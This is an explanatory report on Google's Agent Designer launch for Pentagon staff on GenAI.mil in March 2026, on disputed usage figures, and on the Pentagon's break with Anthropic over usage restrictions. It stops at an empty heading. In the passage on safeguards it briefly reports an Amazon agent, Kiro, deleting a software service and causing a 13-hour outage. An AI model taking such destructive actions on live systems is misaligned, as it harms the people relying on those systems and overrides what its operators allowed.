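# Google's March 2026 AI agents for Pentagon staff and the Pentagon's break with Anthropic

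## The Pentagon's AI suppliers before the dispute

The US Department of Defense buys artificial intelligence from commercial companies, and its relations with three of them changed within eleven days in early 2026. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the products of Anthropic, which makes a model called Claude. Hours later its rival OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced an agreement to put its models on the Pentagon's classified network (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Reaches Agreement With Pentagon to Deploy AI Models*, 2026). The Pentagon then formally named Anthropic a supply chain risk, meaning a supplier whose product endangers national security systems. On Monday 9 March Anthropic filed two lawsuits, one in California and one in the federal appeals court in Washington (O'Brien, *Anthropic sues in federal court*, 2026). Google introduced AI agents for the Pentagon's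 three million staff the next day, though some accounts say the launch came "days after" the lawsuits.

Anyone who lines these dates up will be tempted to see a handover, with one supplier out and two others in. How far that is right depends on what each company was already supplying, and on which of the Pentagon's networks. By the end of 2025 Google held the unclassified portal and Claude was established on classified systems. Most of what follows turns on this difference. (An executive order of September 2025 also styles the Pentagon the Department of War, which is why that name turns up in quotations and titles.)

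### Models and agents

Each of these companies sells a large language model, a program that developers train on massive datasets to recognize patterns in language and generate text, such as an answer to a user's question. Anthropic has Claude, Google has Gemini, OpenAI has the models behind ChatGPT, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has Grok.

An AI agent runs the same sort of model in a loop. Nextgov's *Pentagon adds Google’s latest model to GenAI.mil as usage soars* (2026) describes agents as systems that use a language model to perform tasks "without human intervention at each turn". The user states a goal, and the model chooses a first step and requests a tool for it, such as a search through a folder of documents. The surrounding software runs the search and returns the result, which the model uses to choose its next step. This repeats until the model finishes the task or gets stuck.

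Pentagon staff can build AI agents by describing them in ordinary language in Agent Designer, a feature Google announced on 10 March. *Gemini for Government* (Kelly, 2026), Google's announcement, gives modest examples, such as drafting a read-ahead for a meeting or breaking a large project into a checklist with deadlines. The term "agent" also covers riskier uses. Language models sometimes produce answers that depart from their developers' goals or repeat mistaken judgments from the training data. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted in its August ruling in Anthropic's California case, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), that these risks grow when a model acts as an agent with little or no human supervision.

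### Networks and Impact Levels

The Pentagon runs unclassified work on the Non-Secure Internet Protocol Router Network (NIPRNet), secret work on the Secret Internet Protocol Router Network (SIPRNet), and top secret work on other systems. "Secret" is a formal grade for information whose unauthorised disclosure could seriously damage national security, and "top secret" is the grade above it. Analysts therefore can't use a model available on NIPRNet with secret files until someone installs a copy on SIPRNet and the Pentagon approves it there.

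Commercial models mostly run in the cloud, that is, in data centres that a company such as Google or Amazon operates. The Pentagon therefore grades cloud services as well, by the sensitivity of the data they may hold. It calls the grades Impact Levels. There are four in DISA's *Cloud Computing Security Requirements Guide*, DISA being the Defense Information Systems Agency, the part of the Pentagon that evaluates these services:

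| Impact Level | What the cloud service may hold |
|---|---|
| 2 | Information that the Pentagon has approved for public release, and some other material that needs little protection |
| 4 | Controlled unclassified information, which is not secret but which not everyone may see |
| 5 | Controlled unclassified information, plus unclassified data from national security systems, such as those for intelligence work or for commanding forces |
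| 6 | Classified information up to secret |

DISA's four impact levels go no higher than secret. For data above that level, DISA's *Cloud Service Provider SRG* (2025), a later guide for cloud companies, points to services that the intelligence community offers. Some press reports, such as DW's on the classified-network deals of spring 2026, mention an "Impact Level 7", but it is not one of DISA's four.

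The Pentagon approves individual cloud services rather than whole companies, in two steps. DISA assesses the service, which leads to a provisional authorisation. The official responsible for the system that will use the service must then accept the remaining risk for that use. A company that builds its software on another company's approved cloud inherits that cloud's security controls, but its own software still needs an assessment. An AI developer with no classified data centre of its own therefore has good reason to work through a partner that has one, as Anthropic did.

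### The 2025 contracts

On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The purpose was to develop "agentic AI workflows across a variety of mission areas" (CDAO, 2025). The Pentagon had therefore engaged all four companies to work on agents eight months before Google's announcement of March 2026, and well before anyone in the government had publicly called Anthropic a risk.

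On 16 June, a month before the other companies, OpenAI (2025) announced a pilot with the same office and the same ceiling. The July list appears to include that same award, not a second one. Google announced its July award in *Google Public Sector awarded $200 million contract* (Kelly, 2025), and Anthropic also published a notice of its own. Anthropic's award was a two-year prototype "other transaction" agreement, a type exempt from most ordinary procurement rules.

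The $200 million figure is the most a company could receive and gives little indication of what the Pentagon paid. According to the contract notice quoted in *OpenAI wins $200 million deal to supply AI tools to Defense Department*, the Pentagon committed $1,999,998 to OpenAI at the time of award, about one per cent of the ceiling, for work with an estimated completion date of July 2026. The ceilings were identical for all four companies, so the lead came from where each company's model was running rather than from the awards.

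### Claude on classified systems

Claude became available on classified systems through other companies' products. In November 2024, Anthropic and Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to governments and businesses, announced that US intelligence and defence agencies could use Claude within Palantir's AI platform. Palantir hosted the model on Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, in an environment with Impact Level 6 accreditation, which allows it to handle data classified up to secret. The partners intended Claude to help find patterns in large volumes of data, review documents and help officials make decisions quickly, while leaving the decisions to the officials.

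Anthropic then built versions only for these customers, called Claude Gov. They refuse less often when a user gives them classified material, and they do better with intelligence and defence documents, languages and dialects important to national security, and cybersecurity data. Anthropic announced them on 6 June 2025 in *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025), with access limited to people who work in classified environments. According to the district court, the Pentagon had been using them since March 2025 through the platforms of Anthropic's partners, and defence and intelligence agencies had first used a Claude model in 2024.

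In this arrangement, Anthropic hands over a finished model and others run it. Cloud providers and the Pentagon test each new version before approving it, and Anthropic cannot see Pentagon users' prompts. Anthropic kept a contractual usage policy, which the partners accepted and which always contained two restrictions, against lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

The government continued to approve Anthropic's products and facilities while those restrictions were in place, according to the court. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which vets contractors, gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of checks. In June 2025 the Pentagon and the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, authorised Claude for Impact Levels 4 and 5 and for the "High" grade of FedRAMP, the federal programme for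 assessing cloud products. These are the highest cloud certifications for unclassified data. The July contract followed, and in August Anthropic and the GSA announced an agreement to offer Claude Gov to all three branches of government. The court also found that the Pentagon identified no supply chain risk from Anthropic before 2 March 2026.

The company's Top Secret clearance allowed it to support classified projects but did not in itself approve Claude to run on a top secret network. The Level 5 authorisation covers the same grade of data as the portal where Google was about to provide AI agents, so a missing security grade does not explain Claude's absence from it.

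In February 2026, Axios reported in *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* that Claude had been the first model the Pentagon brought into its classified networks, and that the Pentagon was using ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok only in unclassified settings. A senior administration official who was threatening to drop Anthropic conceded to Axios that replacing Claude quickly would be hard because the other companies were "just behind" in specialised government uses. The official was anonymous, but the concession is more credible because the official had every reason to play down Claude's position.

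### Gemini on GenAI.mil

Until late 2025, Pentagon staff used language models through several separate systems. Some headquarters had an Army workspace, and other staff used models inside data platforms such as the Maven Smart System. On 9 December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a single web portal for all staff, with Google's Gemini for Government as its first model. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, promised AI on three million desktops by the end of that week, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD initiates large-scale rollout of commercial AI models and emerging agentic tools* (2025).

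The portal was for unclassified work. The Department of War's *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025) states that every tool on the portal was certified for Impact Level 5, and Google Cloud (2025) described its product the same way. Gemini for Government could use Google Search and retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up relevant documents and passes them to the model along with the question. The Pentagon presented both as ways to reduce invented answers.

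Gemini was meant to be the first of several models on GenAI.mil, but it was the only one for almost nine months. News of a deal to add Grok came in late December 2025, and Grant's *Google Gemini First Out of the Gate for GenAI in the Military* gave early 2026 as the expected date. In February 2026 the Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership* announced that ChatGPT would follow. Staff got neither until 31 August 2026. Until then, according to Lopez's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, the site had carried a link to Gemini. When Google added agents on 10 March, it had already been running Gemini on the portal for three months. Claude had never been available there, so Gemini did not replace it for GenAI.mil users.

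That counts against the handover reading, at least for the launch itself, but two facts connect the unclassified and classified sides. The first is that Anthropic might have been on the portal too. In the autumn of 2025 it was discussing with the Pentagon how to put Claude on GenAI.mil. The court found that during those talks the Pentagon first told the company to drop its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". The dispute that ended with Claude's removal from classified systems therefore began over the unclassified portal. These talks are weak grounds for concluding that Google got the opening slot because Anthropic objected, since OpenAI and xAI were not on the portal in December either.

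The Pentagon also planned to extend its use of Google's models to classified networks. At the December launch, Michael spoke of taking the portal's models to "the higher classification levels". He repeated the plan on the day the agents came out, telling Bloomberg in *Google to Provide Pentagon With AI Agents for Unclassified Work* (2026) that the Pentagon was starting with unclassified networks "because that's where most of the users are" and would then get to classified and top secret ones. Talks with Google about classified use were under way by then. The Pentagon had this plan before its break with Anthropic, though the break gave it a more pressing reason to act.

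### Chronology

The dates for the dispute up to the lawsuits come from the district court, and the dates for GenAI.mil come from Pentagon and Google announcements.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 July 2025 | The Pentagon announces contracts of up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI |
| August 2025 | Anthropic and the General Services Administration announce an agreement to offer Claude Gov across the federal government |
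| Autumn 2025 | The Pentagon and Anthropic begin talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil |
| 9 December 2025 | GenAI.mil opens with Gemini as its first model |
| 9 January 2026 | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth orders an "any lawful use" clause into the Pentagon's AI contracts |
| February 2026 | The Pentagon announces that ChatGPT will join GenAI.mil |
| 24 February 2026 | Hegseth gives Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses" |
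| 26 February 2026 | Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refuses |
| 27 February 2026 | Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announces that the Pentagon will designate the company a supply chain risk |
| 27 February 2026 | OpenAI reaches an agreement for classified use of its models |
| 2 March 2026 | OpenAI announces added wording on domestic surveillance in its agreement |
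| 3 March 2026 | Hegseth formally designates Anthropic a supply chain risk |
| 5 March 2026 | The Pentagon's chief information officer orders the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days |
| 9 March 2026 | Anthropic files its two lawsuits |
| 10 March 2026 | Google introduces Agent Designer on GenAI.mil |
| 26 March 2026 | The California court grants Anthropic a preliminary injunction |
| April 2026 | The appeals court in Washington declines to suspend a second designation, under a broader law |
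| April 2026 | The Pentagon adds Gemini 3.1 Pro to GenAI.mil |
| Spring 2026 | The Pentagon makes deals with AI companies for its classified networks |
| 27 August 2026 | The California court rules for Anthropic on most of its claims |
| 31 August 2026 | ChatGPT and Grok become available on GenAI.mil |
| By early October 2026 | The Pentagon confirms that it has stopped using Anthropic's products |

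## What Google deployed in March 2026 and how it has been used

In March 2026, Google added Agent Designer to Gemini on GenAI.mil, which Pentagon staff had used since December as a chatbot, typing questions or uploading files. With Agent Designer, they can save a procedure for Gemini to follow and run it again whenever they need it. In *Launch of Agent Designer*, the Department of War promised that the agents could "perform multi-step tasks, ingest various data sources" and that staff could share them with their teams immediately.

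Google also supplied eight ready-made agents, according to press reports of the launch. The agents' tasks included summarising meeting notes, building budgets and checking a proposed action against the national defense strategy, which sets the Pentagon's priorities. How they work is unclear. Kelly does not mention them in his post, and the Pentagon wrote only that there were "several". The strategy check looks like the hardest of these tasks to verify. A model can find the relevant passages, but two officials can read them and disagree about whether the proposal fits, so there is no agreed answer to test the agent against.

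### What an agent can do

Users can build an agent without programming. According to Google Cloud's guide to the commercial version of Agent Designer, the user describes the job in a chat pane and can edit a diagram of the resulting steps. The user can split bigger jobs among subagents and upload files for the agent to consult, though Google Cloud recommends connecting a separate data store for large document libraries. *Workflow Builder overview*, Google Cloud's guide to what appears to be a later version of the tool, describes an added test environment where users can simulate a run before sharing the agent.

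Commercial customers can also connect an agent to Gmail, Google Drive or Jira (a program for tracking projects) and schedule it to run unattended at set times. Neither Kelly nor the Pentagon listed those functions in March, so Pentagon users may not have them. In all of Kelly's examples, the agent produces a document for somebody to read. This suggests that the agent works alone between the instruction and the output, and that a person decides what happens next.

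By mid-April, some of the most popular agents were doing ordinary staff work, a Pentagon official told Breaking Defense (*Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks*, 2026). They drafted after-action reports, which record the lessons of an operation, and staff estimates of what a planned operation would require. Others described images in writing or analysed financial data.

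Within the portal's Level 5 limit, Gemini draws on users' uploaded files and web content. In June the CDAO (2026) added a large internal source by moving GAMECHANGER, a search engine for more than 50,000 defence policy documents, onto the portal. In another version of the notice, the CDAO (2026) said Gemini Enterprise was the first product there to receive the documents. Someone checking a draft against policy should therefore have less need to upload the right policy first.

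The model behind the agents also changes. Gemini 3.1 Pro left preview on the portal in April, eight weeks after commercial customers got it. Karen Dahut, who runs Google Public Sector, told Nextgov that Google separates government users by software instead of building separate data centres, so it can get new models approved faster than its competitors. The drawback for users is that an agent tested in March may be running on a different model by May.

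### A budget agent, step by step

Neither launch announcement shows a complete run of an agent, so the example below is invented. It applies the steps in Google's commercial guides to a job the Pentagon named at the launch, in which a comptroller (the official in charge of a budget) analyses financial data. In this example, the comptroller wants a monthly memo listing every programme that is spending faster than planned.

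1. **Instruction.** The comptroller asks for an agent that compares each programme's spending with its budget and flags any that is more than 5 per cent ahead. Agent Designer proposes the steps. An error can already enter here, because "spending" could mean money the Pentagon has committed in contracts or money it has paid out, and the two can be far apart.
2. **Data.** The comptroller uploads the budget and the latest spending file. If the budget is last quarter's version, the agent can do everything else correctly and still produce a wrong memo.
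3. **Test.** The comptroller tries the agent on a month whose answer is already known. This is the first human check and probably the best chance to catch either mistake. Google advises testing at every stage, but a user in a hurry can skip it.
4. **Run.** Gemini reads the files, matches the programmes, works out the differences and writes the memo. It may misread a column or drop a row, and no person sees the intermediate steps unless they go looking.
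5. **Review.** The comptroller reads the memo before sending it on. This is the second human check, and Breaking Defense describes it as something users are "supposed to" do.

A reader who knows the programmes may well spot a wrong figure at the last step, but a missing programme is much harder to notice because nothing in the memo shows that it is missing. To find it, the reader has to go back to the spreadsheet, which uses up some of the time the agent saved. The risk grows when the comptroller shares the agent, because colleagues who run it haven't seen the test or the reasoning behind the instruction.

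### Users, prompts and training in March

According to press reports at the launch, 1.2 million people had used Gemini on the portal since December. They had entered 40 million prompts and uploaded over 4 million documents, and 26,000 people had completed training.

That works out at about 33 prompts per user, or between two and three a week for somebody who joined on the first day, which is light use for an office tool. But the average doesn't show how evenly use was spread. If a tenth of the users had written 200 prompts each, the rest would have averaged about 15. Prompts are also a poor measure of value, since a user who needs five attempts to get a usable answer adds five to the total.

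Even if all 26,000 people who completed the training were also users, about 98 per cent of users had started without it. The ratio doesn't show how many of them needed the training or had learned elsewhere. Kelly mentions regular training sessions and office hours that Google held with the CDAO, but it is unclear whether the 26,000 includes people who attended those.

The Pentagon had caught up only slightly on training by June, when Michael said that 50,000 people had signed up and that there was a waiting list. That is about 3 per cent of the 1.5 million users he gave at the same event, and signing up does not mean they finished the training. Some units, such as the 82nd Airborne Division, got more help from a CDAO team that Collins (2026) describes in *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation*.

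Thorough training takes much longer than the phrase "no coding experience needed" might suggest. *New Army Command and General Staff College course creates AI sharpshooters* (Hauck, 2026) describes a 48-hour elective in which 130 officers learned how language models work and then built agents for their next units. Nearly two thirds had little or no experience using AI in an operational setting. The instructors expect nearly three times as many graduates next year, which would still be a few hundred people.

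### Daily, weekly and cumulative users

In published figures for GenAI.mil, the number of people who have ever used it is often confused with the number who use it every day. Much of the confusion goes back to 12 June, when Michael said that 1.5 million people were "using AI every day". DefenseScoop's headline, *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026), left out "every day", while The Next Web's *The Pentagon’s AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (2026) reported "1.5 million daily users".

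The daily reading is almost certainly wrong, because eleven days later the CDAO counted just over 1.6 million people who had used the portal at all, and nearly all of them would have had to use it every day. In September James Mazol, the deputy under secretary for research and engineering, said that 1.7 million people had used GenAI.mil and that about half a million seemed to use generative AI "pretty much every day" (Harper 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*). By that estimate, daily users were about 29 per cent of everyone who had tried the portal, or one in six of the whole workforce. Yet in November *Defense leaders scale agents for mission advantage*, a Defense One page sponsored by Google, still claimed "1.7 million daily users", more than three times Mazol's estimate.

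In the same week in September that Mazol put the portal's total users at 1.7 million, the Pentagon's top AI officer said it had had more than 2 million in a single week (Graham, 2026). A portal can't have more users in one week than in its whole existence, so either the 2 million counts something other than distinct people or the 1.7 million was out of date. The second seems likelier, because officials had been repeating 1.7 million since the start of July. ChatGPT and Grok had joined the portal on 31 August, so by then its users were no longer all Gemini users.

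| Date | Figure | What it counts | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 500,000 | Cumulative users after one week | Google |
| Early February 2026 | Over 1 million | Cumulative users | Pentagon |
| March | 1.2 million | Cumulative users | Press reports of the launch |
| 23 April | 1.2 million and 1.3 million | Cumulative users in the first case, "actively" using it in the second | Two Pentagon officials on the same day |
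| 12 June | 1.5 million | Called daily, almost certainly cumulative | Pentagon (Michael) |
| 23 June | Over 1.6 million | Cumulative users | Pentagon (CDAO) |
| Early July | Almost 1.7 million | Cumulative users | Pentagon (Cameron Stanley, its chief digital and AI officer) |
| 22 September | 1.7 million | Cumulative users | Pentagon (Mazol) |
| 22 September | About 500,000 | People who use AI nearly every day | Pentagon (Mazol) |
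| September | Over 2 million | Users in one week | Pentagon (its top AI officer) |
| November | 1.7 million | Called daily, almost certainly cumulative | Google-sponsored page |

The July figure comes from *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the Pentagon again gave 1.7 million when it added ChatGPT and Grok. Every number in the table comes from the buyer or the seller, who both want the portal to look popular, or from press reports that presumably relied on one of them.

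The starting figure for the portal's growth is also doubtful. Michael spoke of 80,000 AI users in December 2025, and The Next Web treated this as the portal's user count at launch, although Dahut claims half a million users within a week. Mazol dates the same 80,000 to the beginning of the second Trump administration, almost a year earlier. SOAA's *Despite Early Missteps, GenAI.mil Could Be a Force Multiplier* gives about 700,000 users for NIPRGPT, an older Pentagon chatbot for unclassified work, which is hard to reconcile with 80,000 AI users on either date. If that is right, many of the portal's "new" users were switching from another tool.

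The portal already had more than a million users in early February, three weeks before Trump's order against Anthropic, according to DefenseScoop's *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil* (2026). That is well over half of the total officials were giving in September. Google had not taken these users from Claude, but Anthropic's exclusion did spare it a future competitor. Officials had told DefenseScoop in December that a panel on the site suggested Claude was coming soon, along with ChatGPT and Grok.

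### Agents built and agents used

Staff built over 40,000 agents in the first week, according to a second Google-sponsored page, Defense One's *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies*. Stanley had expected each user to build a handful at most, or perhaps a handful in all (the wording allows either). A Pentagon official told Breaking Defense that the total was over 103,000 by mid-April, and the sponsored page puts it at more than half a million by November.

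By these figures, staff created agents fastest in the first week, then added roughly 16,000 a week until mid-April and about 14,000 a week from then until November. The later rate is uncertain because officials gave conflicting totals in the summer. In June the CDAO wrote of "hundreds of thousands" of agents, while about a week later Stanley said more than 100,000, according to Executive Gov (2026). Stanley may have been repeating the April figure.

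How often people run the agents matters more than how many exist, since building one takes only a description and no one is responsible for deleting it. The official told Breaking Defense that there had been over 1.1 million sessions by mid-April, counting each time a user ran an agent as one session, and that the rate was then about 180,000 a week. The average since launch was about 220,000 a week, so use had fallen from its early level, as one would expect after people had tried the feature out.

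The 180,000 weekly sessions averaged fewer than two for each of the 103,000 agents. A few popular agents probably accounted for a large share of the sessions, leaving many that hardly anybody ran. Even if every session had come from a different person, only about one in seven of the portal's users would have run an agent that week, and the true share must be lower because some people ran several sessions. Most people on GenAI.mil were therefore still using Gemini as a chatbot in April. Officials do not appear to have published a session count for the autumn, so the half-million agents in November are little evidence of whether this has changed.

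An undated Pentagon post that CDO Magazine (2026) reported in May gives a lower count of 870,000 sessions, along with 57 million prompts and 6.9 million documents. The post probably dates from early April, about nine days before the official spoke to Breaking Defense. If so, people entered about 17 million prompts in the month or so after the launch, somewhat faster than in the winter.

Computing power may limit further growth, because an agent can call the model many times for one task. Stanley told a conference in September that the spread of AI into everything "scares me, mainly because of capacity", and he wants the Pentagon to match the size of the model to the job. In April, Dahut said the portal had run with "zero latency issues and zero downtime", which may well have been true at the level of use then.

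### Evidence that it saves time

Most of the evidence is individual cases that Pentagon officials selected, including two they gave Nextgov in April. A user at Navy Recruiting Command built an automated database of personnel and accounts with Gemini in three months, a job that would otherwise have taken several years. The database saves an estimated ten weeks of labour a year. A laboratory director at the Defense Logistics Agency, which buys and distributes military supplies, cut the time needed to draft statements of work "from weeks to hours", which helped the laboratory secure $1 million in last-minute funding.

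Both accounts are believable, and language models draft well. But the "several years" is a guess about a project that never happened, and neither account includes the time spent checking or the mistakes found. The two users also may not have built agents, so these cases support Gemini in general more than the March launch.

Officials' favorite example is writing reports to Congress. Congress required about 1,400 reports in 2020, up from 500 in 2000 (Fortune, 2026). DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026) describes a case that Jacob Glassman, a deputy assistant secretary in the research directorate, presented at a conference in April. A team had lost people and still owed Congress a report, so Glassman told its members to use GenAI.mil. A week later they told him it was the best report they had written in five years. Glassman did not name the report, and the team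 was judging its own work.

Michael described staff loading their papers into the tool and getting a draft in five hours instead of 200. This sounds more like an illustration than a measurement. If all 1,400 reports saved that much time, the total would be about 273,000 hours a year, or the work of some 130 full-time employees. That would help the offices concerned but is tiny compared with a workforce of three million. Neither official explained how staff check the drafts before sending them to Congress, where an invented fact could mislead the people who oversee the Pentagon.

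Glassman doubts that there will be "cold, hard metrics" for the gains, and compares measuring them to measuring what offices gained when they replaced typewriters with PCs. His point is fair for the whole department but less convincing for a single kind of document, because the Pentagon could time two groups of staff, one with Gemini and one without, and have a third group grade the work without knowing which group produced it.

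High user numbers are weaker evidence that a tool is useful when people are pressed to use it, and officials disagree about whether Pentagon staff were. Gavin Kliger, the Pentagon's chief data officer, called the growth "organic" and said the department doesn't prescribe how staff use AI. But Hegseth wrote to the whole force in December that he expected every member to log in and use the portal immediately. Glassman said that staff were "pressurized to use it" after a resignation programme had cut their numbers and the war with Iran had added to their work, and that leaders were "cattle-driving" everything into GenAI.mil. Five of the six military branches had made it their preferred system. Many of the 1.7 million users may therefore have logged in because of orders and a lack of alternatives, though this is a less likely explanation for the half a million who use it almost daily.

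### Complaints and safeguards

The fullest account from users covers the portal's first two weeks, before it had agents. DefenseScoop's *The era of GenAI.mil is here* (2025) draws on interviews with service members and officials, most of them anonymous. An infantry corporal had drafted standard operating procedures with Gemini and found that it covered points he had missed, and a senior Army official called it one of the best models the force had received. Others had first seen the portal as a pop-up and wondered whether someone had hacked their computers.

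The most specific criticism came from a defence official who had followed the Pentagon's earlier models. The official said Gemini drew on stored web content by default, which was "catastrophic for accuracy in any context". Users could switch this off, but nobody had trained them to, and beginners wouldn't know the setting existed. The Pentagon had presented search as a way to reduce invented answers. The official's verdict is probably too sweeping, because the effect of search on accuracy depends on the quality of the source. Google told DefenseScoop that the product retrieves material from several kinds of media and pointed to a document on how it curates its index, but did not answer the specific questions.

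The same official said people were "furious" that the portal could do less than NIPRGPT, which the Pentagon was shutting down. A reservist who used Gemini to write 60-day training plans said the plans were usable but had too little military terminology and were padded with "AI slop". Several people wanted to know who could read their prompts. These complaints come from a small, self-selected group, and Google has since changed the model and added features, so they are more useful for identifying possible problems than for estimating how common those problems are.

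In December the official guidance was little more than a ban on uploading personal data. By June Michael was saying that the Pentagon had written out its policies clearly and put "guardrails" in place. He compared the portal to a web browser, which staff can also misuse and which also has rules. The comparison works for forbidden searches but less well for agents, which, unlike browsers, can write memos.

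At a conference that spring, Robert Malpass, a deputy chief digital and AI officer at the Pentagon, praised a team that tests the safety and reliability of work involving AI, though the remarks Breaking Defense quoted include no results. An anonymous official who spoke to Breaking Defense offered the Level 5 authorisation as reassurance about safety, but it shows only that the service protects sensitive data, not that an agent adds up a budget correctly. The failures that Breaking Defense set against these assurances all happened outside the Pentagon. In the most serious, first reported by the *Financial Times*, an Amazon agent called Kiro deleted a software service to rebuild it and caused a 13-hour outage. An agent can do that only if it has permission to change live systems, which the drafting agents that Google and the Pentagon described in March would not need.

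Outside reviewers have so far looked at the Pentagon's oversight of AI in general. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Pentagon office overseeing the responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts as of February 2026, a month before the agents arrived, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).

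The Pentagon's inspector general began a related review on 29 June to check which recommendations from five of its earlier reports were still open (DoW Office of Inspector General, *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations*, 2026). Two of those reports concern quantum technologies. The most relevant report, on how the CDAO governs and buys AI, dates from November 2024, more than a year before GenAI.mil opened. The memorandum announcing the review does not name GenAI.mil, and the review was not set up to measure how often Gemini gives Pentagon staff wrong answers.

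## The disagreement over what the military may do with Claude

During the GenAI.mil talks, the Pentagon demanded an "all lawful uses" clause, which would have let it and its contractors use Claude for anything the law allows. In response, Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon had worked under both restrictions until then.

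### What the two restrictions covered

A usage policy lists what customers promise not to do with a product. By January 2026, Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon's partners was looser than its policy for ordinary customers. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, it allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, certain kinds of intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations (breaking into or damaging an adversary's computers). Anthropic says in its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) that it "largely agreed" to the Pentagon's clause apart from the two exceptions.

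The restriction on lethal autonomous warfare applied to weapons that choose and attack a target without a person making the decision. The military could still use Claude to sift intelligence, suggest targets or help plan a strike, as long as a person decided whether to fire. In June 2026 Amodei told Bloomberg that Anthropic did not know whether the military had used Claude in connection with a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which killed 156 people by Amnesty International's count. He said that such use would not have broken the restriction.

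The other restriction covered only mass surveillance of Americans. Claude could work on foreigners' communications, and presumably on those of an individual American whom a court had allowed the government to watch.

Neither "mass surveillance" nor "lethal autonomous warfare" has a settled meaning in US law, so the Pentagon had a fair complaint. A senior official told Axios that both terms had a large grey area and that the Pentagon could not negotiate with a supplier over individual cases. But "all lawful uses" is also unclear, because government lawyers decide what is lawful, often in secret, and the people affected may never learn enough to challenge those decisions.

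### The talks from December to January

Amodei negotiated mainly with Michael, the under secretary. From 4 December 2025 to 4 March 2026 they exchanged emails and draft contract language, much of which became public through Anthropic's lawsuit.

The talks went wrong almost at once. *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that in early December Michael asked Amodei what would happen if hypersonic missiles were flying towards the United States and Claude could help stop them, and that Amodei's answer outraged him. Michael later told the court that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon's showdown with Anthropic* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) reports that the two sides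 gave "starkly different accounts" of the exchange. Anthropic denied that Amodei gave that answer and said it had agreed to let the military use Claude for missile defence.

The district court understood Michael's version to describe Anthropic offering to make exceptions. Both sides may have been sincere. An executive who says "call us and we'll work it out" may think he is being flexible, while an official imagining a missile minutes from impact hears a company asking for a say in the response. Missile defence was a poor test case anyway, because it relies on radar and purpose-built software, and a chatbot's maker is unlikely to obstruct it.

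On 9 January Hegseth made the Pentagon's negotiating position general policy. In a section of his AI strategy memorandum headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", he gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. After that, Michael could not easily exempt Anthropic, because doing so would go against Hegseth's written instruction. Axios reported that the Pentagon was also pressing Google, OpenAI and xAI to accept the same standard.

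Michael wrote to Amodei that month, after weeks of silence, that he was "hoping that we are closer to engaging with your revised POV". On 15 January Amodei instead sent a detailed explanation of the proposed guardrails, based on how the models behave and where they fail, and said he did not want to second-guess the Pentagon's operational expertise. Michael called the guardrails "just not workable" and offered "one more chance to align on core principles", according to The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026). He also wrote that the Pentagon sees no distinction between defensive and offensive weapons. This suggests Anthropic had proposed treating the two differently, which would fit its position on missile defence.

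Michael had a possible conflict of interest. The Guardian and ProPublica reported that his financial disclosures showed he had held stock in xAI, a rival of Anthropic. That does not mean the stock influenced him, and Hegseth's memorandum would have bound any negotiator.

Meanwhile, both sides made their case in public. In January, Amodei published a long essay calling for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI within democracies. News outlets, citing unnamed sources, described the talks, and Amodei and Michael complained to each other about the "noise".

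### The operation in Venezuela

On 3 January 2026 US forces raided Caracas and captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. News organisations reported in February that the military had used Claude in the operation through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir, but they did not report what Claude did. Afterwards someone at Anthropic spoke to someone at Palantir, and the two sides disagree about what that conversation meant.

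According to the Pentagon, the Anthropic executive asked whether the military had used Claude in the raid, in a way that implied disapproval because US forces had shot people. Michael included the incident in his memorandum justifying Anthropic's exclusion. An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company had not discussed specific operations with the Pentagon, and had not raised concerns with industry partners "outside of routine discussions on strictly technical matters".

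These accounts conflict less than they seem to. A technical discussion could easily have touched on the raid, and a question about whether the software worked can sound like a question about whether it should have been used. According to the district court, the government's documents do not show whether the executive was worried about Claude's abilities, about morality or law, or about something else, and Michael identified nothing that Anthropic had done to stop the use. Before the exclusion, Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to the use. Michael's account is also second-hand, because the executive made the remark to a contractor.

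Still, the episode probably hardened the Pentagon's position considerably. Ma (2026), in *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'*, reports Michael's account of when defence leaders realised how much they depended on Claude and that they could lose access to it. That worry is worth taking seriously even if the worst version of the phone call is untrue, because the military had only one advanced model on its classified networks and the supplier was then disputing the contract.

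### The February deadline

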